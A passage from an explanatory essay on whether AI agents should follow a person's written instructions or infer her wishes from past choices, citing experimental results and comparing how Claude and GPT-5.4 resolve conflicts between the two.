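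Showing gave better predictions for 46% of people and stating did for 28%, while the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% of people picked the copy that predicted them better, which was not clearly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Since 82% chose a copy they expected to do at least as well as the other, the problem was wrong expectations rather than carelessness.

Scoring the methods on only 13 new choices probably makes people look worse at judging them than they are. A single lucky prediction changes a score by about 8 percentage points, more than the average difference between the methods. Some people who seemed to pick the worse copy may have picked the one that would have served them better over a hundred choices. And because the methods differed so little on average, a wrong pick usually made little difference. The experiment is better evidence that people can't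 easily tell which method suits them than that they choose badly when the difference is large.

Ana may also have reasons to prefer a method that predicts her less well. If she gives the agent written instructions, she can reread them, correct them and complain if the agent disobeys. An agent that infers her wishes from her past choices may be right more often, but it is harder to argue with, and it will assume that she wants to go on as before. She has the authority to choose a less accurate method, just as she has the authority to sell the house at a bad time.

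The agent can still help her make an informed choice between the two methods. For a month, it could apply both to small matters such as groceries and appointments, without acting on the results, and then show her how often each had matched what she decided. The test would be less informative about selling a house, which she will do only once and which hardly resembles buying groceries.

If she doesn't choose, someone else's decision takes effect. Ellis and Huang also gave AIs a person's instructions and past choices when the two pointed to different gambles. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, probably because their developers had trained them differently. Two people with the same instructions and past choices could therefore get different results from different products, without either person having decided which should count for more.
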